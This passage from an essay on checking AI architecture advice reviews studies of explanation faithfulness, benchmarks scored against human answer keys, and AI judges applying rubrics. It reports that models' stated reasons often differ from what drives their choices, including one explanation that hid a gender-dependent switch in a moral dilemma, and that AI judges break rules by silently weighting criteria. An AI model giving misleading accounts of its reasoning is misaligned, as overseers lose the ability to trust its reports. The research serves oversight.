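Here *dᵢ* is the first option's lead on attribute *i*, in levels, and *bᵢ* is how strongly that attribute influences the model's choices. The constant *b₀* captures any general tendency to pick the first option. The inferred driver of a predicted choice is the attribute whose product *bᵢdᵢ* most favours that choice. Suppose *b* is 0.9 for reliability and 0.6 for maintainability, and the first option leads by one level on reliability and two on maintainability. The products are 0.9 and 1.2, so maintainability is the inferred driver.

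Across software, medicine and public policy, the formula predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices on new problems, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute a model named as most important matched the one inferred to drive its choices only 61 per cent of the time overall, and 55.9 per cent of the time in software. The software results ranged from 37 per cent for GPT-5-nano with little reasoning to 77 per cent for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning.

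Some of these mismatched reports may still be accurate, because the inferred driver is an estimate from a formula that gets about a fifth of the choices wrong. A model might also take "most important" to mean the attribute with the largest *b*, which is reliability in the example. All the models were also small. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that "I chose B mainly for ease of change" accurately describes how the adviser chose.

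Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more encouraging results with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer, in this case another AI model, predict its answer to a similar case. Their measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

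For example, if explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement. The models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to information about how they make decisions.

But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five observer models into making the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The tasks were short, two-way choices on topics such as heart disease and income, so the percentages may not apply to a page of architecture advice.

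Other studies also give mixed results on whether models can explain their own decisions accurately. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained models to choose according to set weights and concluded that the models could describe those weights. In *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, Claude rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 per cent of cases, but the weights fitted to the models' decisions showed that the models relied on it less than the lender did. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explained their predictions more faithfully, but Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend with size among proprietary models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations, and that asking a model for reasons may change its decision.

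A record can justify a decision even if the reasons in it came after the decision, just as a proof can be valid even if the mathematician guessed the theorem first. Whatever led the adviser to B, its total is 70 with the stated weights, and the load test will give the same result.

Unlike a proof, a record is selective. An adviser that settled on B early may have collected the facts that favour it, so a short list of drawbacks is weak evidence that B has few. Somebody other than the adviser should therefore add to that list. The adviser may also use different weights for the company's next question, so the company should have it state them again.

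The company can quickly test whether the written reasons are enough to support the decision. It could remove the decision and the totals from the record, then ask an engineer who hasn't seen the advice to choose using the context, options, weights and scores that remain. If the engineer can't reach B, the record is missing a reason. If the engineer chooses B, the written reasons are sufficient, but the scores could still be wrong and the queue could still be hosted in another country.

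## Comparing AI output with the work of human architects

An engineer who tries to reach B from the adviser's record still relies on the adviser's options and scores. For a more independent check, the clinic company could give an experienced architect the same problem without showing her the advice, then compare the two answers. Researchers often test AI systems this way, treating the human answer as correct and scoring the model on whether it matches. How to interpret that score depends on whether the problem has one good answer or several.

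### Questions with one right answer

Some architecture questions have one right answer. *SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) contains 2,154 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as design patterns, quality attributes and ways of handling growth, each with four options and one correct answer. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, got between 89.3 and 94.2 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

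The three researchers first wrote 2,191 questions, then discarded 37 as ambiguous or out of scope. Discarding ambiguous questions makes sense for a test of knowledge, but it would also remove the clinic company's question, because whether six engineers should split their application is ambiguous until somebody decides how much each consideration matters. Santilli and colleagues state that their test doesn't measure open-ended design decisions on a concrete system, and they describe a high score as a necessary first filter. An adviser needs to know what a standby database does to give useful advice about Option A, but it could still recommend the wrong design for this company.

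Santilli and colleagues also tested whether models can connect design choices to their effects, which comes closer to judging tradeoffs. Accuracy in this category fell as the questions got longer. Claude Opus 4.6 got 94.9 per cent of the shortest questions right and 87.8 per cent of the longest, although its accuracy across all categories rose from 90.4 to 95.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that longer questions of this kind contain more plausible but wrong solutions.

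This is only weak evidence that a detailed request leads to worse advice. Judging from the percentages, the category had only 39 short questions, so one answer changes the result by 2.6 points. The long questions were also different questions, not the short ones with more detail added. And the models had to reply with a single letter, whereas an adviser can work through a problem at length.

### Similarity to a human decision record

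*Context Matters* tested models on over 4,500 decision records from 750 open-source repositories. Each model received a record's title, with or without the project's earlier records, and wrote the rest. The researchers then scored how closely the result resembled what the project's developers had written.

The simplest scores of this kind count shared words. Suppose the human record says "We will keep one application and add a standby database", and two models write the following:

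- "We will keep one application and skip the standby database."
- "The booking program stays whole, with a second database ready to take over."

The first sentence rejects the standby, but it scores 80 per cent because eight of its ten words appear in the human record. The second sentence describes the same decision as the human record but scores only 15 per cent, because it shares just two of its 13 words with that record.

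BLEU, one of the scores in the study, counts shared sequences of words. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.019 when given only the title and 0.087 when given the project's three most recent records. Those records contained information about the project's technology and earlier choices, but they were also examples of the team's writing style. Gemini's records averaged 1,123 tokens (words or pieces of words) without the earlier records and 680 with them, while the human records averaged 527. Some of the improvement could therefore come from imitating the team's style, and it is hard to tell how much.

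Another score, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare meanings, so changes in wording affect it less. But it still compares each answer with a single human record. All 32 combinations of model and context scored between 0.815 and 0.844, and the study concludes that a small model with suitable context can write records comparable in quality to those of much larger models. The scores show only that the records were about equally similar to the human ones.

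According to the study, its scores measure "replication fidelity rather than absolute generation quality". Replication fidelity is how well a model reproduces the human record. Some of those records contained little more than a link to a wiki page or design document that gave the reasons. A model that wrote out valid reasons in full lost marks because its text didn't resemble the link.

A sound alternative choice scores poorly in much the same way. The title "Sending reminders" doesn't determine whether a team should use a message queue or a program that runs every five minutes. If the team chose the queue, a good argument for the five-minute program will score poorly because it shares few sentences with the team's record and reaches a different conclusion. A recommendation to use the queue will score well even if the team's choice was a mistake.

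Adnan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) present *ArchBench*, a shared platform for testing models on architecture tasks. It also scores decision records by similarity, but they warn that such measures "may not fully capture architectural quality".

An AI judge could in principle recognise a good alternative to the human decision, but only if its instructions allow it to. In *Exploring the Reasoning Depth of Small Language Models in Software Architecture*, Vo, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested ten small models on 95 decision records. They added a score from an AI judge because similarity scores can't detect a design that is well written but wrong. They instructed the judge to rate how well an answer fits both standard architectural patterns and the human decision, so a good alternative can still lose marks.

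This also makes another of their findings hard to interpret. Vo and colleagues asked each model for three solutions to each problem, and report that when small models gave very varied solutions, the content was often invented or unsound. Small models probably do produce more nonsense, but three different solutions can't all match one human decision, so a score based partly on matching that decision would penalise variety even if all three were sound.

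### Reasons and facts missing from the key

Comparing arguments instead of words avoids some of these problems. For *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100 architecture problems from the programming sites Stack Overflow and GitHub, along with the decisions people had reached and their arguments for them. Five models then wrote arguments for the same decisions. The models' answers included between 63 and 72 per cent of the human arguments, but only about 27 per cent of the models' arguments matched a human one.

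If the human answers were a complete key, nearly three quarters of what the models wrote would be wrong. Zhou and colleagues looked at the unmatched arguments and found that most of them were useful. Out of every 100 arguments from the models:

- about 27 matched a human argument
- 64 to 69 were helpful points that the human experts hadn't mentioned
- four or five were of uncertain correctness
- two or three were potentially misleading

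Counting the helpful extra arguments as correct raises the share of good arguments from 27 per cent to over 90. The first figure is low mainly because the answer key is incomplete, since someone answering on Stack Overflow has no reason to list every argument for a decision. "Helpful" is a fairly low standard, though, because an adviser could make ten helpful remarks about message queues without mentioning the one fact that should decide whether to use one.

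An answer key can also contain things that the model had no way of knowing. In *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the written requirements for 68 projects and asked for a diagram of each system's components and connections. When compared with the projects' reference diagrams, the models' diagrams recovered components much better than connections. Of the 233 missed connections that the researchers examined, 65 (28 per cent) couldn't be derived from the requirements, so a model could only have guessed them.

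The incomplete requirements don't fully explain the models' low scores. Li and colleagues scored the models' connections using F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a model's connections that are in the reference with the share of the reference's connections that the model found. When they counted only the reference connections that the requirements directly supported, the overall score was still about 0.11.

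Li and colleagues also had an AI judge rate each diagram, because they accept that the same requirements can lead to several reasonable designs. Different systems came out ahead on similarity to the references and on the judge's ratings, so an overseer who looked only at similarity would have chosen the lower-rated system. Qwen3-Coder, working inside an agent framework, drew the diagrams whose overall structure was closest to the references. The judge rated GPT-5 with a plain request higher, giving it 3.87 out of 5 for completeness against Qwen3-Coder's 2.97, and 3.39 for the soundness of the architecture against 2.84.

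The clinic company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its architect recommends A because she knows that the only engineer who has run a message queue is leaving in the spring. Nobody has told the adviser this, and it recommends B. The mismatch shows that the company left an important fact out of its request. It may also show that the adviser should have asked who would run the queue, but the mismatch isn't evidence that the adviser reasoned badly from the facts it had.

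### Listing risks and knowing which ones matter

An architecture review gives researchers more to compare than a single decision does. *Towards Supporting Quality Architecture Evaluation with LLM Tools* (Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues, 2026) used an ATAM exercise from a university course. Nine teams of six students spent four weeks examining a plan to split one application into services. The researchers discarded two teams' low-quality work and gave the other teams' reports to Microsoft Copilot, which looked for risks, sensitivity points and tradeoffs in the same scenarios. Two of the researchers, each with over 20 years' experience, did the exercise as experts, and a third checked their work.

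According to the abstract, the model produced "better and more accurate results" in most cases. Copilot certainly produced longer lists. One team identified risks in four of its scenarios, while Copilot identified risks in nine. For another team, both lists contained the same four scenarios. The experts found far fewer problems, and their summary lists only two risks across four quality attributes.

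The detailed results are less favourable to Copilot than the abstract. Capilla and colleagues report that it tended to suggest risks for almost every scenario, whether or not they were critical, and the researchers disregarded several of its suggestions. They conclude that models outperform people at generating candidate risks but "not necessarily" at evaluating them. This conclusion fits the evidence better than the abstract does, because finding more risks doesn't mean assessing them more accurately.

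Copilot's severity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, also differed from the researchers'. For one team, the researchers gave the speed of encryption a 1, but Copilot gave it a 3. For another, they gave dependence on a single supplier a 2, and Copilot gave it a 1. Because Copilot rated one issue higher than the researchers did and the other lower, adjusting all its ratings by the same amount would not correct them.

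The comparison has other weaknesses as a test of whether Copilot beats people. Copilot worked from the students' reports, so it may have been adding to risks they had already found. The experts built their reference scenarios by refining those of the two best teams, so those scenarios weren't independent of the students' work either. Copilot's longer lists of tradeoffs included some about cost and usability, which the students had been told to ignore. Capilla and colleagues also say that decisions such as whether to prefer security to performance often depend on the customer, so neither the experts nor Copilot could settle them from the design alone.

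Longer lists have an advantage if the score counts only how many of the experts' risks the adviser found. Suppose the experts consider four of B's risks critical. An adviser that lists 20 risks, including those four, gets a perfect score, but the night engineer has to work out which 16 are less important. The company could instead ask the adviser for its four most serious risks. If only one of them is on the experts' list, the adviser is good at listing risks but poor at ranking them.

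### Re-running 39 published reviews

In *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026) tried the same idea on a larger scale. They had AI agents redo 18 ATAM and 21 SAAM reviews from published papers. Four agents played a customer, a manager, an architect and an evaluation team. The manager might propose a scenario, for example, and the architect could reject it if it conflicted with the system's constraints. The agents saw a summary of each system and its goals but not the human reviewers' findings.

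The most expensive version, which used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, cost about $0.40 a run. An ATAM review took just under five minutes on average, and a SAAM review took six and a half. Kakran and colleagues compare these figures with three to four person-weeks and $5,000 to $10,000 for a human ATAM review.

The saving is real but smaller than those figures suggest, because the agents did only part of the work. Much of the time in a human review goes into getting facts and priorities from people. The agents received these in a summary, and the customer agent could answer questions only from the text it had. Kakran and colleagues call such clean input a best case. They also had to correct the summaries, because the model that extracted them from the papers had missed scenarios in seven of the 39 cases and invented minor details in two. The ATAM reports were noticeably better when the input included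 raw scenarios from the original review, and collecting those scenarios is one of the expensive parts of a review.

Two of the researchers and an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the agents' reports from 1 to 5 on relevance and completeness. Relevance meant how specifically the risks and scenarios applied to the system under review. Completeness meant how many of the critical points in the original human report the agents had found. The average ratings for the SAAM reports were as follows.

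| Model running the agents | Relevance: AI judge | Relevance: people | Completeness: AI judge | Completeness: people | Conciseness: AI judge | Conciseness: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.74 | 4.38 | 3.18 | 3.71 | 4.19 | 4.54 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.89 | 4.29 | 3.24 | 3.75 | 4.10 | 4.29 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.47 | 3.92 | 4.23 | 3.88 | 3.89 | 2.96 |

The AI judge and the human evaluators ranked the three models in opposite orders for relevance, with Claude first for the judge and last for the humans. Both rated Claude's reports the most complete and the least concise, but the judge gave Claude a much larger lead on completeness.

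The length of the reports probably explains some of this. Claude's agents produced 17,901 tokens per SAAM review, over six times as many as Gemini's. The people marked reports down for listing minor risks alongside critical ones, while the judge may have given credit for the extra material. The definition of relevance may also have contributed, because a trivial risk can be entirely specific to the system. The judge was Gemini and it ranked Gemini last, so bias towards its own model doesn't explain the ranking.

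Neither ranking can safely be treated as correct. There were only two human raters, and they had helped build the system they were rating. An overseer who reported only one set of scores would give the clinic company a clear recommendation about which model to use, but the other set would contradict it.

No single combination of model and method achieved both of the abstract's headline scores, 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness. These scores match the best human ratings in the results, but they come from different reviews. The relevance score is for Gemini on ATAM reviews, where its completeness was 3.5. The completeness score is for Claude on SAAM reviews, where its relevance was 3.9.

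Completeness gives no credit for a good point missing from the human report. For example, the original reviewers of Wargame 2000, a missile-defence simulation, had not considered the time and cost of running realistic simulations. Claude's agents raised this, and Kakran and colleagues considered it a critical concern, but under their definition it could not increase the completeness score.

Some of the published reviews might also have been in the models' training data, so the models could have reproduced findings rather than worked them out. The agents' wording had little in common with the originals, so direct copying is unlikely, but a model can reproduce a finding in different words. Zhou and colleagues avoided this risk by using only discussions that began after their models' training data ended. The clinic company's own problem avoids it too, because nobody has published an answer to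 it.

The agents' cheap reviews are most useful to the company before its one-day meeting. The company already has scenarios and a utility tree to give the agents. The borrowed engineer could spend half an hour crossing the minor risks off the agents' list, then bring the rest to the meeting as questions.

### When architects disagree with a model

*LLMs as Assistants in Software Architecture Design* (Cervantes, Cai and Kazman, 2026) compared decisions by models and human architects on several design problems. The models suggested relevant options, but the architects often disagreed with or distrusted them because the models lacked context and were inconsistent. Cervantes and colleagues recommend using models to generate options and as a sounding board, while people make the final decisions.

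Those two complaints call for different responses. If the model lacked context, the company can supply the missing facts and ask again. An overseer can detect inconsistency without a human answer for comparison by asking the same question several times and checking whether the recommendation changes for no reason.

Disagreement alone is little evidence of who is right. The clinic company's night engineer and sales director choose different designs from the same scores, and nobody would conclude that one of them is incompetent. An overseer needs to know how often architects disagree with each other before treating an AI's disagreement with an architect as an error. If two architects agree on 12 out of 20 decisions, an adviser that matches each of them on 11 agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other.

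Using several human answers helps, but it favours the popular choice. Suppose two of three architects choose A for the clinic company's problem and the third chooses B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so their rate of agreement is 33 per cent. An AI adviser that recommends A matches two of the three architects, or 67 per cent, so it seems to agree with the architects more than they agree with each other. An adviser that recommends B matches only 33 per cent, even if its advice accounts for something the two supporters of A missed.

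Reviewers can also judge a design by whether it meets its requirements, even if it differs from their own. In *Better Together*, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2026) guided a model through Attribute-Driven Design, a method that builds an architecture step by step from its most important requirements. They compared one resulting design with a proven solution and had four professional architects evaluate another. They report that the designs satisfied the main requirements but the most critical and subtle decisions still needed human guidance. Four reviewers are few, but judging designs against their requirements allows more than one to pass, unlike comparing them with a single proven solution.

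### Giving credit for near-best answers

If several answers can be good, an evaluation can give credit for any answer near the top of a ranking. Shu and Zhao (2025) tested this outside software in *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?*. They described 400 American homes to seven models and asked which package of energy improvements, such as a heat pump with extra insulation, would reduce each home's carbon dioxide emissions the most, and which would pay for itself the soonest.

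The answer key came from physics simulations and cost data instead of a human expert, which let Shu and Zhao rank every option for every home and check whether a model's choice was the best, in the top three or in the top five. They sorted the 16 packages into ten groups before scoring, so picking a group at random would succeed 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the time, respectively.

| Question | Measure | Best option | Best three | Best five |
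|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cut in emissions | Average of seven models | 38.8% | 69.6% | 79.0% |
| Largest cut in emissions | Highest model score | 54.5% | 86.3% | 92.8% |
| Shortest payback | Average of seven models | 11.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |
| Shortest payback | Highest model score | 14.3% | 44.0% | 52.5% |

Crediting near-best options greatly changes the result for emissions, because the models missed the best package more often than not but most of their choices were near the top. The extra credit helps much less than it seems to for payback, where the average score for the best five options is 32.6 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from random choice.

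Scores that far below chance suggest a systematic mistake. Shu and Zhao found that most models chose the package with the lowest purchase price and ignored how much energy it would save. The payback period is the cost divided by the yearly saving, so a $3,000 package that saves $150 a year takes 20 years to pay for itself, while an $8,000 package that saves $800 a year takes 10. When the researchers reminded the models to consider both cost and savings, the models discussed both but often made the same final recommendation.

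The more generous scoring therefore separates models that narrowly miss the best answer from models that reason about the question wrongly. But rank is a crude measure of how close an answer is to the best one. Suppose the best package saves 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A second-best package that saves 3.9 tonnes is almost as good, whereas one that saves 2 tonnes loses half the benefit, yet both earn the same credit for being in the best three. Reporting the shortfall, which is the value of the best option minus the value of the chosen one, would be more informative. Here it is 0.1 tonnes in the first case and 2 tonnes in the second.

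Shortfalls work well for the homes because each question names a single goal. The clinic company has several goals, so the shortfall depends on how they are weighted. Choosing A has a shortfall of 12 points with the sales director's weights, and choosing B has a shortfall of 8 points with the night engineer's. The company can report both figures, but it can't combine them into one until its people agree on the weights.

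For the homes, the models agreed with each other less often than chance would predict, so polling several of them wouldn't have been a good substitute for an answer key. For emissions, the two most accurate models were among those that differed most from the rest, so following the majority could have meant ignoring the best advice.

The models named in these studies are all older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. Zhou and colleagues tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Shu and Zhao's models came out between September 2024 and February 2025. Newer models may well avoid the payback mistake and pick out critical risks better, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The problems with human answer keys remain, and better models could make them worse, because a model loses marks when it finds a better design than the reference.

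### Using a human answer without treating it as the key

The clinic company can still learn a lot from a second opinion if it compares the full answers, not just the recommendations. The borrowed engineer would receive the same written request as the adviser and write her own decision record before seeing the advice. If she read the advice first, she might accept its list of options without thinking of others. Suppose she recommends A. The adviser would score zero if the company only checked whether the recommendations matched, but comparing the two records is more useful.

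| Point | Borrowed engineer | AI adviser | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | One application can handle 600 requests a second | One application cannot handle it | Run a load test |
| Alerts | Under B, somebody must answer the queue's alerts at night | Not mentioned | Ask the six engineers who would do it |
| Reminder crashes | Not mentioned | Under A, a crash could stop patients from booking | Crash the reminder code on a test machine |
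| Weight on ease of change | 0.2 | 0.4 | Decide which is closer to the company's priorities |

Either the adviser or the engineer could turn out to be wrong about the load. The adviser missed the alerts and the engineer missed the reminder crashes, so each caught a problem the other didn't. Only the last row shows a disagreement about priorities, and the adviser shouldn't lose marks for it if it openly stated how it weighed them.

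This would take perhaps half a day of the engineer's time, which is too much to spend on every question the company asks an adviser but reasonable for a decision that would take months to reverse, such as splitting the application.

If the engineer and the adviser both recommended B, the company would still need the load test, because they may have learned from the same articles about services and could both be wrong about what one application can handle.

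## Grading with rubrics and the weights they leave out

The clinic company can't spend half a day of an engineer's time on every question it asks an adviser. It could write a rubric once and have an AI judge apply it to each new recommendation. Suppose the judge has to score each design on availability, ease of change and ease of operation, then choose the better design overall. B scores higher on the first two criteria and A on the third. Without weights, the rubric doesn't determine a winner, so an AI judge that picks one has supplied the weights itself.

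The company can find out whether a rubric decides a case before asking any judge. With its earlier scores for the two designs, the gap between their totals is

A − B = −20*a* − 40*c* + 60*p*

where *a*, *c* and *p* are the weights on availability, ease of change and ease of operation, and add up to 1. If the rubric allows any weights at all, the gap can be anywhere from −40 to +60. If the stakeholders fix availability at 0.4 and put ease of change between 0.2 and 0.4, the gap runs from −12 to +8, so either design could still win. If they narrow that range to between 0.3 and 0.4, the gap runs from −12 to −2, and B wins whichever weight they settle on.

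Pan and colleagues use the same test, counting a verdict as supported only if every weighting the rubric allows gives the same winner. They use the term "silent value completion" for naming a winner without that support and without stating the extra premise.

### What AI judges do when criteria conflict

To measure how often this happens, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench from problems far simpler than architecture. Software generates 700 small tasks, such as comparing two numbers or converting units, and writes four responses to each, giving six pairs per task. Each response passes or fails five criteria: a correct answer, two supporting facts, a set format, a word limit and a required word. A program checks every mark. Of the 4,200 pairs, one response dominates in 2,566, the marks are identical in 289, and the criteria conflict in 1,345.

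In one of the conflicts, the question is whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both responses are correct. The first includes both supporting facts but goes over the nine-word limit, while the second is short enough but omits one of the facts.

Under the instructions, the judge may name a winner only if one response dominates the other, and may not use weights, priorities or majority voting. The test had four versions. The judge either read the responses or received only the verified marks, and had either a single "tie" label for both equality and conflict or separate labels for "equal" and "underdetermined". Comparing the versions helps to distinguish judges that break the rule from those that misread the responses or have no suitable label.

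When the marks are verified and the labels are separate, a judge has almost nothing to do except apply the rule. In this version, six downloadable models running without step-by-step reasoning got every dominance and equality pair right. However, five of them still named a winner in 9 to 26 per cent of the conflicts, and the sixth did so in 81 per cent.

Many of those verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response in both orders, and that response always did better on more criteria than the other. The models behaved as if they were simply counting the criteria each response won, which the instructions prohibited.

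Counting criteria is a poor rule for the clinic company because the result depends on how the rubric's author divided up the list. B wins two to one on the rubric above. If the author splits ease of operation into night repairs, monitoring and training new staff, and A is better on all three, A wins three to two even though neither design has changed.

Turning on reasoning mostly stops models from breaking the rule. With it on, three models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements on verified marks. GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, read the responses itself and left all 400 conflicts undecided, as instructed.

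But ordinary rubrics rarely include such an instruction. When Pan and colleagues removed it but still allowed "underdetermined" as an answer, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 176 of the 400 conflicts. In 119 of these, about 30 per cent of the total, it stated no premise for weighing the criteria. It named a winner in 66 per cent of cases where one response led by two criteria to one, as B does, and in 96 per cent where the lead was four to one.

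The model hadn't violated any instruction, and assuming equal weights can be reasonable if the judge states that assumption. The percentages may not apply to the clinic company, because the output format changed along with the instruction and architecture advice is very different from arithmetic puzzles with a required word. Still, telling a judge how to handle a conflict takes almost no effort.

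A judge can also follow the rule and still name a winner where people see a conflict. Pan and colleagues tested this on 23 pairs of chat responses where four people had agreed that each response was better in some respect. Despite the explicit rule, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 judgements because one response dominated in the marks it had given. Similarly, a judge that mistakenly rates B as easier to operate than A would find no tradeoff to report.

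### Declaring the missing weights

As a remedy, Pan and colleagues propose taking the final verdict away from the judge. A person or model marks each criterion, and a program checks whether all the allowed weightings give the same winner. If they don't, the result stays open until somebody states another premise, such as a narrower range for one weight, and the program runs again. A separate check compares the results with the choices of the people whose priorities are supposed to count.

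The test used 30,425 comparisons of chatbots in which people had judged four criteria and picked an overall winner. Dominance alone decided 78.0 per cent of the comparisons. Assuming that each criterion had a weight between 0.2 and 0.4 raised this to 80.5 per cent. Where the person had picked a clear winner, the dominance verdicts contradicted that choice 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent for the verdicts added by the weight assumption.

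Stakeholders who find it hard to state a range of weights can instead choose between pairs of options, and their choices can be used to work out which weights fit. Pan and colleagues did this for 80 people, using up to four choices from each. No set of weights fitted the choices of two people. For the others, using the weights settled 110 additional comparisons out of 4,847. People had a clear preference in 106 of these, and the result contradicted it in 16. That 15 per cent error rate suggests that four quick choices aren't enough to learn what the night engineer wants. The company could use such choices to get a first estimate, then show the engineer what it implies for A and B.

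People differ in how they mark the criteria as well as in how they weight them. In the same data, the researchers replaced each person's marks with the average of three other people's. The dominance rule then contradicted that person's overall choice in 28.8 per cent of cases, up from 0.6 per cent with the person's own marks. The night engineer and the sales director agree on all six scores for A and B, so their dispute is easier to resolve than many real ones would be.

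### Measuring agreement

When there is no answer key, overseers often compare two judges with each other. The share of marks on which they agree can be misleading, because two judges who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Bass and colleagues reported for their risk themes, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

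A kappa of 0 means that judges agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose two judges mark 100 pieces of advice on two criteria. On each criterion they disagree about 20 pieces, and each judge is the stricter one on 10 of those 20.

| Criterion | Both pass | Both fail | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the current load | 75 | 5 | 80% | 74.5% | 0.22 |
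| Explains how night repairs would work | 45 | 35 | 80% | 50.5% | 0.60 |

On the first criterion, each judge passes 85 pieces. Two judges who passed 85 per cent at random would both pass 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25 per cent and both fail 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 per cent, so they would agree 74.5 per cent of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22. The raw agreement is the same on the second criterion, but kappa is much higher because the judges failed more pieces, which lowers the agreement expected by chance.

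*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a test in which two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, marked three research agents' answers to 65 open-ended questions against 931 criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5 per cent of the marks, with a kappa of 0.53, which implies they would have agreed on about 54 per cent by chance. They disagreed on 27.9 per cent of the criteria that involved critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15 per cent of those that involved listing items or going into depth. Keywords determined which criteria counted as critical analysis, so the categories are rough. The result still matters for advice on tradeoffs, because most of the important criteria there call for critical analysis.

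The two judges ranked the three agents in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant with Claude's marks (p = 0.003) and not with Gemini's (p = 0.219). A company that used only one judge could therefore be too confident, or not confident enough, that one agent was better.

### Why agreement is not validity

Two judges may agree because they are both right or because they share a habit. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) studied this in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* with three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). Each judge scored two models' answers to 100 writing tasks after recalling relevant knowledge and writing its own rubric. The correlation between the judges' scores averaged about 0.24. When the judges used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria under them, the correlation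 rose to about 0.62. Sharing a complete rubric made little further difference.

Song and colleagues conclude that much of the reported agreement between AI judges comes from the shared rubric rather than shared judgement. A more charitable interpretation is that judges with different rubrics were answering different questions, and the shared rubric headings got them to answer the same one. Either way, the headings added no information about the writing. A company that gives two judges the same rubric and sees them agree has learned little about whether their marks are correct.

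One task asked for a pitch to investors from an education company in China, and the pitch forecast rapid growth in paid after-school tutoring. The three judges each gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and projections, but all missed that China had banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021. When they had to recall relevant facts before marking, Claude lowered its score from 9.3 to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9. The judges agreed less because two of them had noticed a serious problem.

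An adviser's plan to send patient data through a foreign message queue could get past a panel of judges in a similar way. The plan might be clearly written with sensible headings, and judges using a rubric for clarity, depth and feasibility wouldn't have to check whether the clinics' contracts allow the transfer.

For the two models, recalling facts first raised agreement on educational and academic writing, where professional standards exist, and lowered it slightly on literature. Song and colleagues had no human marks for comparison, so they can't show that the new scores were more accurate overall.

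The AI judges also agreed much more about averages than about single answers. The correlation between judges was 0.99 when they ranked 32 models by average score, but 0.72 for individual outputs. The first figure is high partly because the models ranged from very weak to strong. A company that compares two advisers over many questions can therefore rely on AI judges more than a company that wants a grade for one page about B.

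An overseer can find some problems only by inspecting the judges' raw output. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used five AI judges to mark an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Their checks found answers that had been cut off, and one judge that reported invented facts where no other judge did. They recommend using ordinary code for checks against known facts, and using an AI judge only for criteria that a rubric can define. They also warn that judges that agree may still share a bias, which only independent expert grading could reveal, and they hadn't yet done that grading.

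### When the experts disagree

Expert grades don't always provide a single standard either. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 AI-generated product ideas. The experts had at least five years' experience in their fields and used a shared rubric with criteria such as technical validity, user need and market size.

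The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters and missing scores. For ideas about language technology, alpha was 0.48 on market size, −0.03 on technical validity and −0.23 on user need. A negative value means that the experts agreed less than chance would predict. In materials chemistry, alpha for technical validity was −0.28. Technical validity isn't just a matter of taste, so this much disagreement is surprising. Some of it may arise because experts scored technical validity only for ideas they had already rated as specific enough, which left a narrower range to tell apart.

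The experts' judgments overlapped more when the researchers looked only at which ideas each expert scored above their own median. This comparison needs care because the overlap measure doesn't correct for chance. If two people each picked half of the ideas at random, about a third of the ideas picked by either would be picked by both.

The experts' disagreement had a pattern. An AI judge usually predicted an expert's new scores better when it had seen that expert's earlier scores than when it had seen other experts' scores. The earlier scores would have been of little use if the experts had been scoring carelessly. Hirota and colleagues argue that a pooled score can therefore be an unreliable target for a judge, because it may not reflect any expert's actual standard.

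The clinic company could apply this by asking for one assessment from the night engineer's point of view and another from the sales director's, then reporting both. Averaging them would hide the disagreement that the company has to resolve. An AI judge that imitates the engineer would also copy any factual mistakes the engineer makes, so load limits and repair times need a separate check.

### How many questions and how many judges

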